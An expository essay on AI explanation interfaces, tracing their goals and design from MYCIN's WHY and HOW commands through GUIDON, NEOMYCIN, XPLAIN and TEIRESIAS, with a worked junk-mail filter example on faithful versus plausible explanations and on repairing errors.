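# Explanation interfaces in artificial intelligence: what they are for, how they developed, and how they work in medicine, activity recognition, simulators and robots

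## What is an explanation interface, and what is it for?

An explanation interface is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that shows a person why the system reached a conclusion or took an action. Some also let the person correct the system. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the builders of MYCIN, a Stanford research program that advised physicians on treating infections, added a command that displayed the rule that had generated the program's latest question. Later examples include a heat map over a medical scan and a robot's account of why it stopped halfway through a task.

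Most of this research is now called explainable AI, or XAI, and much of it concerns algorithms. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 146 papers and complains that designers often treat the presentation of an explanation as secondary. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveys 53 publications and starts from the judgement that XAI research has had limited success in producing the explanations users need.

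An invented junk-mail filter, much simpler than a real one, can serve as an example. It adds up points for each message and moves anything with 4 points or more to the junk folder. A message gets 4.5 points if it comes from a mail server that is new to the filter, 1 point if it contains a link and half a point if it contains the word "payment". It loses 3 points if the sender is in the reader's address book. A school changes its mail provider and writes to parents from a new address, with a link for the payment for a trip. The letter scores 4.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6 and goes to the junk folder, where a parent finds it a week later.

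### The parts of the interface

The filter's explanation comes from a record of the points that each message earned. An explanation that replays such a record is called a trace explanation. A neural network leaves no list of steps that a person could read, so developers use a separate method to compute an explanation. The result is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. LIME, a widely cited method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case and takes the scores from that model.

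The person then needs a place to see the explanation or ask for it. In the papers that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed, the most common pictures are heat maps, bar charts and trend lines, and text is also common. Cappuccio and colleagues say the distinction between generating an explanation and presenting it came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military research agency, which ran a large XAI programme from 2017 to 2021.

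A complete interface also has a channel for correction, which many systems lack. Definitions in the field do not require one. Cappuccio and colleagues adopt the definition from Chromik and Butz's *Human-XAI Interaction*, which describes the interface as "the sum of outputs of an XAI system that the user can directly interact ...". A user can interact with outputs, by zooming in or asking for more detail, without changing the system that produced them. In the mail program, a "not junk" button would be a narrow correction channel, because it accepts a corrected answer but not a corrected reason. A page where the parent could edit the points would be a wide one.

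### Questions that people ask

People put different questions to a system, and an interface that answers one of them well may have nothing to offer on the next.

| Question | What the person wants to know | Answer for the school's letter |
|---|---|---|
| What? | What the system concluded | Junk, with 6 points against a limit of 4 |
| Why? | What led to this result | New server 4.5, link 1, "payment" 0.5 |
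| Why not? | Why some other result did not come out | The new address is not in the address book; with it there, the letter would have scored 3 and reached the inbox |
| How? | How the system works in general | The full list of points and the limit |
| What if? | What the system would do if something were different | Without the link and the word "payment": 4.5 points, still junk |

Feature attributions answer why questions. Counterfactual explanations answer why-not and what-if questions by showing a small change to the input that would alter the output. Both are popular. Cappuccio and colleagues count 32 uses of feature importance and 28 of counterfactuals.

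The answers also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, such as the points on the school's letter. A global explanation covers the whole system, which here is the full points list. The local one is quicker to read, but the parent would not learn from it alone that any organisation with a new mail provider is about to have the same problem. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, report a study by Alam with a simulated diagnosis system, in which local explanations improved people's immediate satisfaction, while global ones affected how well they felt they understood the system at the end. Feeling that one understands a system is weaker evidence of understanding than correctly predicting what it will do next, and a person can do one without the other.

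Working out which question a person has in mind is harder than it looks from the table. MYCIN's builders found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, the information about the patient and what had come up earlier in the conversation. "Why is this junk?" is also ambiguous. The parent may want to see the points, or may want to know why a new server should count against a letter at all. The answer to the second question, something like "senders of junk mail change servers often", is not in the record. It is a justification, which gives the reason a rule is right rather than just reporting that the system used it.

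### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the system's output. The points record is faithful because the filter reached its result by adding those numbers.

Suppose the company behind the filter finds the record too ugly to show customers and adds a second program that writes a friendly sentence about each message in the junk folder. For the school's letter, it writes, "This message asks for money and contains a link." Both things are true of the letter and typical of junk mail, so the parent will probably accept the explanation. But it is only plausible, not faithful, because the new server alone was enough to send the letter to the junk folder. If the parent persuades the school to leave out the link and the word "payment", the next letter will go there too.

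Developers of real systems can also produce explanations that don't show how the system reached its output. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the option of training a second neural network to generate explanations for the first, without explicitly identifying the features that the first one uses. It illustrates the programme's aims with an image classifier that labels a picture as a cat, and an interface that adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. This description fits a cat, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the classifier relied on those features or on something else in the picture, such as a sofa in the background.

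Another approach to the same problem, which DARPA called model induction, is to experiment on an opaque system from outside and infer a simpler model that behaves in much the same way. DARPA's programme manager acknowledged to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that the simpler model may not be the exact algorithm in the black box. It could match the original in most cases but be wrong about the one the user wants explained.

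Faithfulness is not sufficient either. The early symbolic systems could replay their own inference steps, but Gunning and Aha judge that they still did not give users what they needed to understand them, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself an adequate explanation.

### The goals, from 1973 to DARPA

Medicine was an early source of the demand that programs explain their reasoning and let experts correct it. Gorry wrote *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973) after his group at MIT had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry doubted that its method, formal decision analysis, could be the sole basis for helping clinicians. He argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to explain its reasons in terms a physician could understand. It had to show the expert the steps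 of a deduction and the facts behind them, "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". The user should also be able to find out easily what the program knew about a subject.

MYCIN's builders later called this a landmark essay. They extended the argument from the experts who build a system to the physicians who would only consult it, and in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) they gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations:

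- understanding, because builders have to maintain the system's knowledge and users have to apply it well;
- debugging, because builders add that knowledge piece by piece and need to see what the system does with it;
- education, because users who feel that they learn something are likely to come back;
- acceptance, because potential users and managers who find the reasoning sensible on several test cases will more readily trust the system on new ones;
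- persuasion, because physicians are morally and legally responsible for their actions, so they must understand a recommendation and sometimes need convincing.

In practice, debugging came first. MYCIN's original command printed rules in the programming language LISP for the programmer, and the English version for physicians came later. There was also some evidence that explanations mattered for acceptance. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. The survey measured what physicians wanted, so it leaves open whether explanations improved their decisions.

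Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, had offered a similar list of four functions, in which persuasion is needed only when the user does not expect the advice. In both lists, the people building the system are the ones who look for errors. Gorry's expert both used the program and improved it, but here those roles belong to different people, and the clinician only uses the system.

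Three decades later, DARPA drew up a list with a different emphasis, for systems that learn from data. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective contractors that every system must combine an "explainable model" with an "explanation interface". The intended user was someone who depends on the system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst or a drone operator. The interface was to explain individual decisions to this user, make the system's overall strengths and weaknesses clear, and convey how the system would behave in future. DARPA's public page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the result as "explanation dialogues". Eleven teams built prototypes and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most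 of them online and unsupervised.

This list replaces persuasion with appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to doubt the system. Education is still a goal, but its subject has changed. MYCIN's users were meant to learn some medicine, while DARPA's were meant to form a good mental model, which is their own picture of how the system works and lets them predict what it will do.

Gunning's slides give less weight to correction. They list a fourth aim, to convey how to correct the system's mistakes, but add the word "perhaps", and the evaluation plan lists "Correctability" under "Extra Credit". One slide pairs six questions that users have today with six statements they should be able to make once the system explains itself. The last question, "How do I correct an error?", is paired with "I know why you erred", which covers the cause of the error but not how to correct it. By the end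 of the programme, its managers were more interested in correction. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues highlight a Berkeley result in which a system that could take advice from its user gained more trust than explanations alone had produced, and they expect people to prefer systems that they can quickly correct.

### Where the goals conflict

Persuasion and debugging conflict the most. The friendly sentence about the school's letter is persuasive because it is short, true and matches what everyone knows about junk mail, but it also hides the error. Mueller and colleagues warn that an explanation can persuade people without improving their understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, and more explanatory material may only make a system feel more trustworthy. Users may then over-rely on the system, accepting its output when it is wrong. Mueller and colleagues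 therefore count justified mistrust as a good outcome of an explanation, though a company that judges its interface by how often users accept the recommendation would count it as a failure.

A display with enough detail for a developer can also be too much for a patient or a trainee. Wallis and Shortliffe tried to solve this problem with a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user. Every concept in a causal chain had a complexity score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program displayed the two ends of the chain and any concepts whose complexity lay between the user's level and a ceiling two points higher. Each request for more detail raised the ceiling by two.

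A beginner, at level 3, who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told in two steps that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes the stones. Asking once for more detail added two more steps, bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asked about the bone breakdown read about bone-dissolving cells and a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP. No single text would have suited both users. But if the knowledge base held a mistake about bone breakdown, the beginner would not see it in the two-step explanation.

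Designers can decide whom an interface is for, but some don't record it. In the tally by Cappuccio and colleagues, 48 interfaces were for experts in a field such as medicine, 38 for non-experts and 22 for AI specialists; for 21, the intended user was unspecified. A system can also affect people who never use it. The school never sees the filter, though it has the strongest reason to challenge what happened to its letter. CSIRO's *XAI Interface*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, includes contestability, people's ability to challenge an outcome, among the principles that such an interface serves.

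### From a wrong result to a repair

Finding an error and repairing it takes several steps, and each of them needs different information.

Someone first has to notice that a result is wrong, which requires seeing the result and having something to compare it with, such as an expectation or independent knowledge of the case. The parent went looking because another parent had mentioned the trip. Mueller and colleagues describe surprise as the normal trigger for wanting an explanation. In Alam's study, explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the simulated system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Explanations may therefore fail to expose a wrong answer that looks right, because users who aren't surprised by it may not open the interface.

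Next, the person needs a way to ask a question and some idea of which questions the system can answer. If they ask "Why is this junk?", the system shows three scores. "Why did this not reach the inbox?" is the better question here, because the system then shows that an entry is missing from the address book.

Faithfulness matters most in locating the cause of a fault. The parent needs to know the actual causes, in enough detail to tell a wrong fact from a wrong rule, which is roughly what Gorry meant by identifying both the facts and the steps. Here the fault could lie in an out-of-date address book or in a rule that is too harsh on new servers. Many displays provide much less than this. Mueller and colleagues present a scorecard with eight levels of support for people who are trying to explain a system to themselves. They put heat maps and similar displays of features at the second level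 and comment that these do not help much by themselves. Examples of failure are at the sixth level and diagnoses of failure at the eighth. They order the levels by the complexity of the reasoning each one supports, and do not claim that a higher level always works better.

To change something, the parent has to know what can be changed and what else the change will affect. Adding the school's new address to the address book lowers the letter's score by 3 points, to 3, and doesn't affect mail from any other sender. Cutting the new-server rule from 4.5 points to 2 lowers the letter's score to 3.5 and affects all incoming mail.

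Both repairs send the letter to the inbox, so the parent can't tell them apart by checking the letter alone. The parent has to run other messages through the changed filter to see the difference. Under the second repair, a fraudulent demand for payment that comes from a new server and contains a link also scores 3.5 and goes to the inbox. The parent therefore needs to compare how the filter sorts a good sample of other mail before and after the change. If the filter keeps learning from new messages, the parent will have to repeat the comparison, because the points checked in March may be different by June.

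## How did the first medical programs explain themselves?

MYCIN's builders could easily add explanations because of how the program stored its medical knowledge. By 1980 it had about 400 separate rules, each short enough to read. Every question it asked a physician came from one of these rules, so it could explain the question just by displaying the rule. These explanations left out a good deal, and researchers spent years trying to supply what was missing.

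### Rules, certainty factors and goals

A MYCIN rule has a premise and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. The Gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. In LISP, the same rule is a short expression made of standard parts such as SAME and CONCLUDE. The builders wrote all the rules from a library of 60 such parts and gave each part an English template with blanks. The program could therefore translate any rule, even a new one, into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

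"Strongly suggestive" stands for 0.8, the rule's certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true. If the premise is uncertain, MYCIN scales the factor down, so a premise with a certainty of 0.5 would reduce 0.8 to 0.4. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Factors of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, make 0.7. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the factors for rival answers can add up to more than 1. In one published consultation, MYCIN identified a single organism as *E. coli* with a factor of 0.74 and as *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.7.

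The program works backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that conclude something about identity and tries them in turn. If a premise depends on a fact that the program does not yet have, such as the organism's category, finding that fact becomes a new goal with its own rules. The program asks the physician for facts that no rule can supply, such as the result of a Gram stain. Each question therefore comes at the end of a chain of goals that starts with the decision about treatment.

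### From RULE to WHY and HOW

While developing MYCIN for his doctorate, Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command called RULE, which printed the current rule in LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the group agreed at their weekly meetings that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question, and they then devised a way to translate the rules. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the translated rule was the only explanation the program could give.

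One rule explains only one step, so Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, changed RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the main goal. He also added HOW, which went down the other branches. Both commands were part of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which was also a tool for repairing the rules. Shortliffe meanwhile wrote a separate facility for answering typed questions at the end of a session, which Carli Scott later expanded. It relied on the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease, with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns, and did not attempt to understand English in any depth.

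### A question about a hospital infection

The published demonstration of WHY and HOW starts at question 15 of a consultation. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering.

The program first states how it has interpreted the command, because "why" alone could mean several things. It answers that the information will help to determine the category of the organism, then displays Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what the consultation has already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. The second part is the condition still open, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If not, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The same rule gives weak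 evidence (0.1) for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The physician types WHY again, and the program explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and displays Rule 003. The blood culture came from a normally sterile source, so if the organism has the same oxygen requirements as a member of its category, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

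Both answers come from a record that the program builds during the consultation, which its builders called the history tree. Each entry in the tree is a goal, together with what the program did to reach it and whether each rule succeeded or failed. The relevant part looks like this:

- Goal: the identity of the organism. Rule 003 needs the category.
  - Goal: the category of the organism. Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught the infection.
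    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. There are no rules for this, so the program asks question 15.

Each WHY moves the explanation up one level, and the program displays the rule that links the two goals. HOW moves the explanation down, and because the statements in the answers are numbered, the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism was facultative. The program answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). To HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

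The last two answers are useful for finding errors. A physician who doubts the conclusion can trace it to a rule or to an earlier answer, which need different corrections. HOW also distinguishes inferences from facts the physician entered, which WHY did not. The first display described both the organism's oxygen requirement and its Gram stain as "already established", although the oxygen requirement was an inference with a certainty of 0.8 and the Gram stain was a laboratory result the physician had entered.

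### Decisions that the program did not make

Why-not questions take more work to answer because the record contains no step to replay. When a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, the program first searches for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. In the example from Scott and colleagues, the only such rule is Rule 033. The program then checks the history tree to find out why the rule did not succeed. Rule 033 requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this one was not round, so it never tried the rule. If the user asks about the shape, the program answers that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

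Other answers of this kind take several questions to reach. In one example, a user asks whether MYCIN found out about the patient's blood count. It never needed to, because only Rule 109 would have used the result. The user asks about Rule 109 and learns that it helps to decide whether an organism is a contaminant, one that got into the sample by accident, and that MYCIN never needed to consider this either. A further question brings up six more or less related rules. One of them, Rule 159, had failed because its first clause, which required some suspicion that the organism was a species of *Corynebacterium*, was false. The user has to ask whether the organism was *Corynebacterium* to learn that MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and seven other candidates instead. Every answer is correct, but the user has to know what to ask next and combine the answers into an explanation.

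These explanations are largely faithful, since they come from the rules and the record of their use. However, the explanation routines read the rules but not the interpreter, the code that applies them. Programmers wrote the necessary information about the interpreter into each routine by hand. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have described a procedure that it no longer followed.

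### What a trace leaves out

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. The rule does not include this reason, so neither WHY nor HOW can display it. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* uses this case to show why physicians need the justification. If a child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, a physician needs to know that the danger is stained teeth to weigh the two harms and decide whether to break the rule.

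The builders could not have just asked the experts to type in the missing reasons. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. They did not think through the chemistry of tetracycline each time they treated a child. A justification also has no natural end. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can stop at the stained teeth or go on to how the drug binds to bone, and how far it should go depends on who is asking.

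The strategy behind the order of the questions is missing too. In one consultation about meningitis, MYCIN asked about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two diseases of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns, in that order. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned the same bacterium, but three others came between them. There was no clinical reason for this sequence, though a student might look for one. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them.

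The order of the clauses inside a rule, however, was often deliberate. In Rule 543, which links steroid treatment with certain bacteria, the program establishes that the infection is meningitis before establishing that it is bacterial. This is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but the rule's author recorded no reason for it, and WHY presents both kinds of order in the same way. Explanation systems in other fields had similar limits, including the one for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training simulator.

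The third omission is that MYCIN did not adjust its explanations to the person asking. Its answer about *Pseudomonas* infections ranked carbenicillin combined with one of several other drugs as the first choice. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that the rule does not give the reason, which is that the drugs reinforce each other. MYCIN showed the same display to experts, who would already know this, and to novices, who would not. Users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several steps at once, but they seldom did. The program also kept little track of the conversation, so users had to name the organism again in each question.

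A user may not share the program's vocabulary. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes informal trials in 1979 of an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. When the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one of them was unsure what to enter because the function was abnormal but not changing. A trace of the program's reasoning would not have explained what "stable" meant in that question.

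### The student who guessed right

William Clancey discovered how much these omissions mattered when he tried to teach with MYCIN. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that was operational in early 1979. It taught MYCIN's rules and used about 200 further rules to manage the conversation with a student. Because the teaching rules were separate from the medical ones, GUIDON could discuss any case that MYCIN could solve. After about an hour of adjustments, it could also tutor a student in structural engineering from another system's rules.

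Clancey had expected MYCIN's explanations to do much of the teaching, and was surprised by how little they could do for a student. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986) describes the exchange that made the problem clear to him. A student suggests that *Neisseria* may be causing an infection. When GUIDON prompts for evidence, the student gives the patient's age, 34, and GUIDON responds that this age is not evidence for *Neisseria*. But MYCIN has a rule connecting *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55, so the student's reasoning agrees with the knowledge GUIDON is supposed to teach.

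GUIDON rejected the answer because MYCIN could not yet apply the rule. Other clauses in the rule's premise, which established that the patient had bacterial meningitis, were still unresolved. The student had guessed at a disease from partial information, as physicians do. MYCIN worked from the top down and would not conclude anything about *Neisseria* until it had settled the more general points. GUIDON would also have rejected any other reason the student offered at that stage.

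GUIDON could not have been made more lenient about ages in general, because the rules do not show which clause provides the evidence. Another rule links *Diplococcus* with patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. Here the age clause only prevents the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The two age clauses look alike in the rule base, but a student who cited this one as evidence for *Diplococcus* would be wrong.

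Clancey based his conclusion on building the tutor and studying its dialogues, not on an experiment that measured what students learned. His work is still strong evidence that the rules lacked this knowledge, because anyone can inspect them and check. The same omissions affected people who had to maintain the system. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify.

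### NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down

To remedy this, Clancey separated the diagnostic procedure from the medical facts. He and Reed Letsinger recorded interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known for his teaching. Beckett often gave advice that contained no medical terms and would apply equally well to other diseases. For instance, he told students to ask general questions before focusing on details, and warned them against "leaving out the important things on top".

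The new program, NEOMYCIN, contains this kind of advice as explicit rules, which Clancey called metarules. One of them is that if a disease has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. The rule doesn't name any disease or cause. A separate part of the knowledge base records that certain bacteria are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, and the program combines the two. NEOMYCIN also covers diseases that a physician could confuse with meningitis, so it has to choose between competing diagnoses.

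When a user asks WHY, NEOMYCIN can answer in terms of the procedure. The explanation still goes up through the goals, but it leaves out tasks that only apply rules. It mentions a task when the focus changes, such as when the program moves from a list of possible diseases to one of them. A student can therefore learn why the program asks a question at a particular point in the consultation, which MYCIN's WHY could not explain.

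The researchers needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what the old clauses were for. At one stage they also rewrote the interpreter as rules in a logic language to make the program's operation easier to examine. This version ran about ten times more slowly, and its procedure was too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original interpreter. They kept the logic language only for the premises of the metarules, which the system compiled into LISP.

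NEOMYCIN, a research system, deliberately left most justifications out of its explanations. Clancey concentrated on strategy partly because it seemed limited enough to describe completely, whereas he regarded the medical reasons behind rules as a "bottomless pit". He had written a small program that tried to give these reasons by relating MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies. Its explanation for the rule on alcoholism was that alcoholics have weaker defences against infection and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms into the lungs. The reader had to supply the remaining steps, including how the bacteria get from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

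### XPLAIN: keeping the programmer's reasons

William Swartout took a different approach. The digitalis adviser in the 1979 trials could already explain itself by turning its code and a record of its steps into English. Digitalis is difficult to prescribe because the effective dose is close to the toxic one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. When the program asked for the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It did not explain how calcium affects sensitivity to digitalis.

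Other explanations included too much detail. An explanation of how the program had handled myxedema, a thyroid disease, included three record-keeping steps irrelevant to a physician, in which the program moved the condition on and off internal lists. The important medical fact, that the program was about to reduce the dose, appeared only as a "factor of reduction" set to 0.67.

Swartout argued that the programmer had known the missing reasons, but that the finished code could work without them. His system, XPLAIN, uses a second program to write the adviser and record why it wrote each part. It starts from two bodies of knowledge. One is a model of medical facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The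 other is a set of general treatment principles, such as lowering the dose of a drug when the patient has a finding that adds to one of the drug's dangerous effects.

The program writer begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle above, searches the model for findings that fit it, and writes a check for each of the two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It keeps breaking goals down until it reaches operations as simple as multiplication, then saves the tree of goals with the facts and principles it used.

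The program then uses that tree to answer "why?" If a user asks why the adviser asks for the potassium level, it replies that it is checking for possible toxicity, explains the effect of low potassium on the heart, adds that digitalis has the same effect, and says it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the next question is about calcium, the explanation is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN can also describe what the program did for a particular patient. In one example, a calcium level of 13 exceeds the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

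The method also exposed a medical error. The old adviser treated myxedema, like high calcium, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. The new principle applied only to findings whose effects add to those of the drug, and myxedema did not qualify. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug accumulates. The adviser should have accounted for it when calculating excretion. This is good evidence that writing down justifications can reveal errors, although this one was found by the system's developer while building the program, rather than by a physician reading its explanations.

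XPLAIN could not explain the constraints on its principles, including the condition that had exposed the error, which Swartout acknowledged would be of medical interest to physicians. It also could not tell users how much a recommendation mattered. If it advised a dose at two in the morning, it could not add that a few hours either way would make little difference.

These explanations required someone to write the medical model and the principles in a form that a program writer could use. Swartout thought this was most of the work, and that generating the code afterwards was comparatively easy. He considered recovering the reasons from an existing program instead, but concluded that this would require the same knowledge and leave more room for ambiguity. XPLAIN remained an incomplete prototype. It reproduced major portions of the old adviser, but had no routines for judging whether the treatment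 was working and no model of how the body excretes the drug.

Swartout and his colleagues continued this work in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. They again generated expert systems from explicit knowledge and kept the design decisions to use in explanations. They also paid more attention to dialogue, so that a user who did not understand an answer could ask a follow-up question and get a different answer. As with XPLAIN, the main drawback was that builders had to adopt the method from the start. A hospital with an old rule-based system could not add it without rebuilding the system's knowledge.

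### Fitting the answer to the user

XPLAIN supplied reasons, but how many a person needs depends on what they already know. The prototype by Wallis and Shortliffe left out steps in a causal chain that were too simple or too complex for the user. This rule could leave out important steps. For example, high calcium in the blood is a simple concept, so an explanation for a fairly expert user would have skipped it, even though it is central to how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. Wallis and Shortliffe therefore also scored each concept for importance. The explanation then included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level of expertise, even if it was too simple.

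They also separated rules that run from a cause to its effect from rules that run the other way. Breakdown of a fetus's red blood cells raises the level of bilirubin, a pigment, in the fluid around it. A program that infers the breakdown from the bilirubin is reasoning from effect to cause, and other causes are possible. The prototype's explanation first describes how the breakdown raises the level and then lists two other causes, both of which involve the mother's blood getting into the fluid. The user can therefore see why the conclusion is uncertain, whereas MYCIN would have displayed only a certainty factor.

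The prototype's builders assigned every score for complexity and importance by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that a better system would correct its picture of the user during the conversation, but they did not concentrate on this. They also left out an English interface, so the readable questions in their published examples are simplified versions of what a user had to type. The examples show what the method can produce but do not test whether it helped physicians or students understand more.

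### Explanations made separately from the reasoning

All of these remedies tie the explanation to the way the system reached its result. In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson treated explanation as a separate problem with its own knowledge. They had a separate program construct an account that led from the data to the conclusion without having to follow the expert system's steps. The account could leave out detours and present the argument in an order that was easier for a reader to follow.

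An explanation can be useful even if it is simplified or constructed afterwards. The physicians Clancey worked with also constructed their reasons afterwards when he asked them to justify a rule, and good teachers often simplify. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful aid to memory. Swartout proposed that a system could deliberately use such "white lies" by describing an older, simpler version of itself before the current one. For example, the old digitalis adviser reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while its successor used a sliding scale. A user could learn the fixed reduction first and then how the sliding scale differed.

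Under Swartout's proposal, the user eventually learns how the program really works, which corrects the earlier explanation. A reconstructed explanation includes no such correction unless somebody adds one. It can be sound in itself and still hide a faulty rule. It can therefore suit a reader who wants to understand the medicine, but it is a poor guide for someone who has to repair the system.

### What physicians wanted, and what happened to MYCIN

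MYCIN's builders worked on explanation for years before they checked whether physicians wanted it, relying on their own intuition and on Gorry's essay. The formal study, a survey of 200 physicians, came almost ten years later, and good explanations ranked first. Randy Teach, an educational psychologist who joined the group in 1980, worked on the survey. He noticed how little anyone had published about explanation and later ran a psychological experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another.

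MYCIN performed well in several formal evaluations but never entered routine clinical use. The obstacles were largely practical, and better explanations would not have removed them. MYCIN ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records, so a physician had to sit at a terminal and type in information that was often already on the patient's chart. In the meningitis consultation above, question 39 was still about risk factors. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, such as those of the blood, the bladder and the membranes around the brain.

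MYCIN's developers removed its medical rules to make EMYCIN, a general framework for building expert systems in other fields, and kept the WHY and HOW commands almost unchanged. Anyone who built a system with EMYCIN got both without having to program them, but the reasons behind the new rules were still missing unless the builder recorded them elsewhere.

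## How does a user correct a system through its explanations?

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands let a physician trace a doubtful conclusion to a rule or an earlier answer, but not change anything. Randall Davis developed those commands in TEIRESIAS, a program that also let an expert correct the rules. It used the record of a consultation to lead the expert from a wrong diagnosis to the gap in the rules, then helped the expert fill it in English. Later systems learned from examples and had no such rules, so their designers had to give users something else to change.

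### From a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session with TEIRESIAS. MYCIN has just diagnosed a blood infection and named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and names two missing organisms, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*. He asks TEIRESIAS to guide the search for the fault, and it starts with *Pseudomonas*.

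*Pseudomonas* came from Rule 184. This rule applies to Gram-negative, rod-shaped, facultative organisms whose category is unknown, and gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The search then takes four steps:

1. The expert says that Rule 184 is correct but should not have applied to this patient, because the organism's category should have been known.
2. TEIRESIAS asks which category MYCIN should have found, and he answers Enterobacteriaceae.
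3. The program displays the two rules that could have concluded this, Rule 116 and Rule 050, and marks the clause that stopped each one. Rule 050, for example, requires that the patient caught the infection in hospital.
4. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS asks for one that would allow it to conclude that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.

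Davis argued that an expert can answer such a request much more easily than a general question about what knowledge the program needs. Much of this knowledge was informal, and the expert might never have put it into words. The search also narrows down what the program should expect, since the new rule has to conclude Enterobacteriaceae and work for this patient.

The expert types a rule that applies when the infection is a primary bacteraemia (the blood infection that MYCIN diagnosed) and the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS relies mainly on keywords and does not parse grammar, so it turns these two conditions into four, and the expert has to edit them. It then compares the edited rule with a summary of six existing rules about category. Rules that mention the site and the infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offers to add a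 clause about the point of entry. The expert agrees, and TEIRESIAS fills in the gastrointestinal tract from the patient's record.

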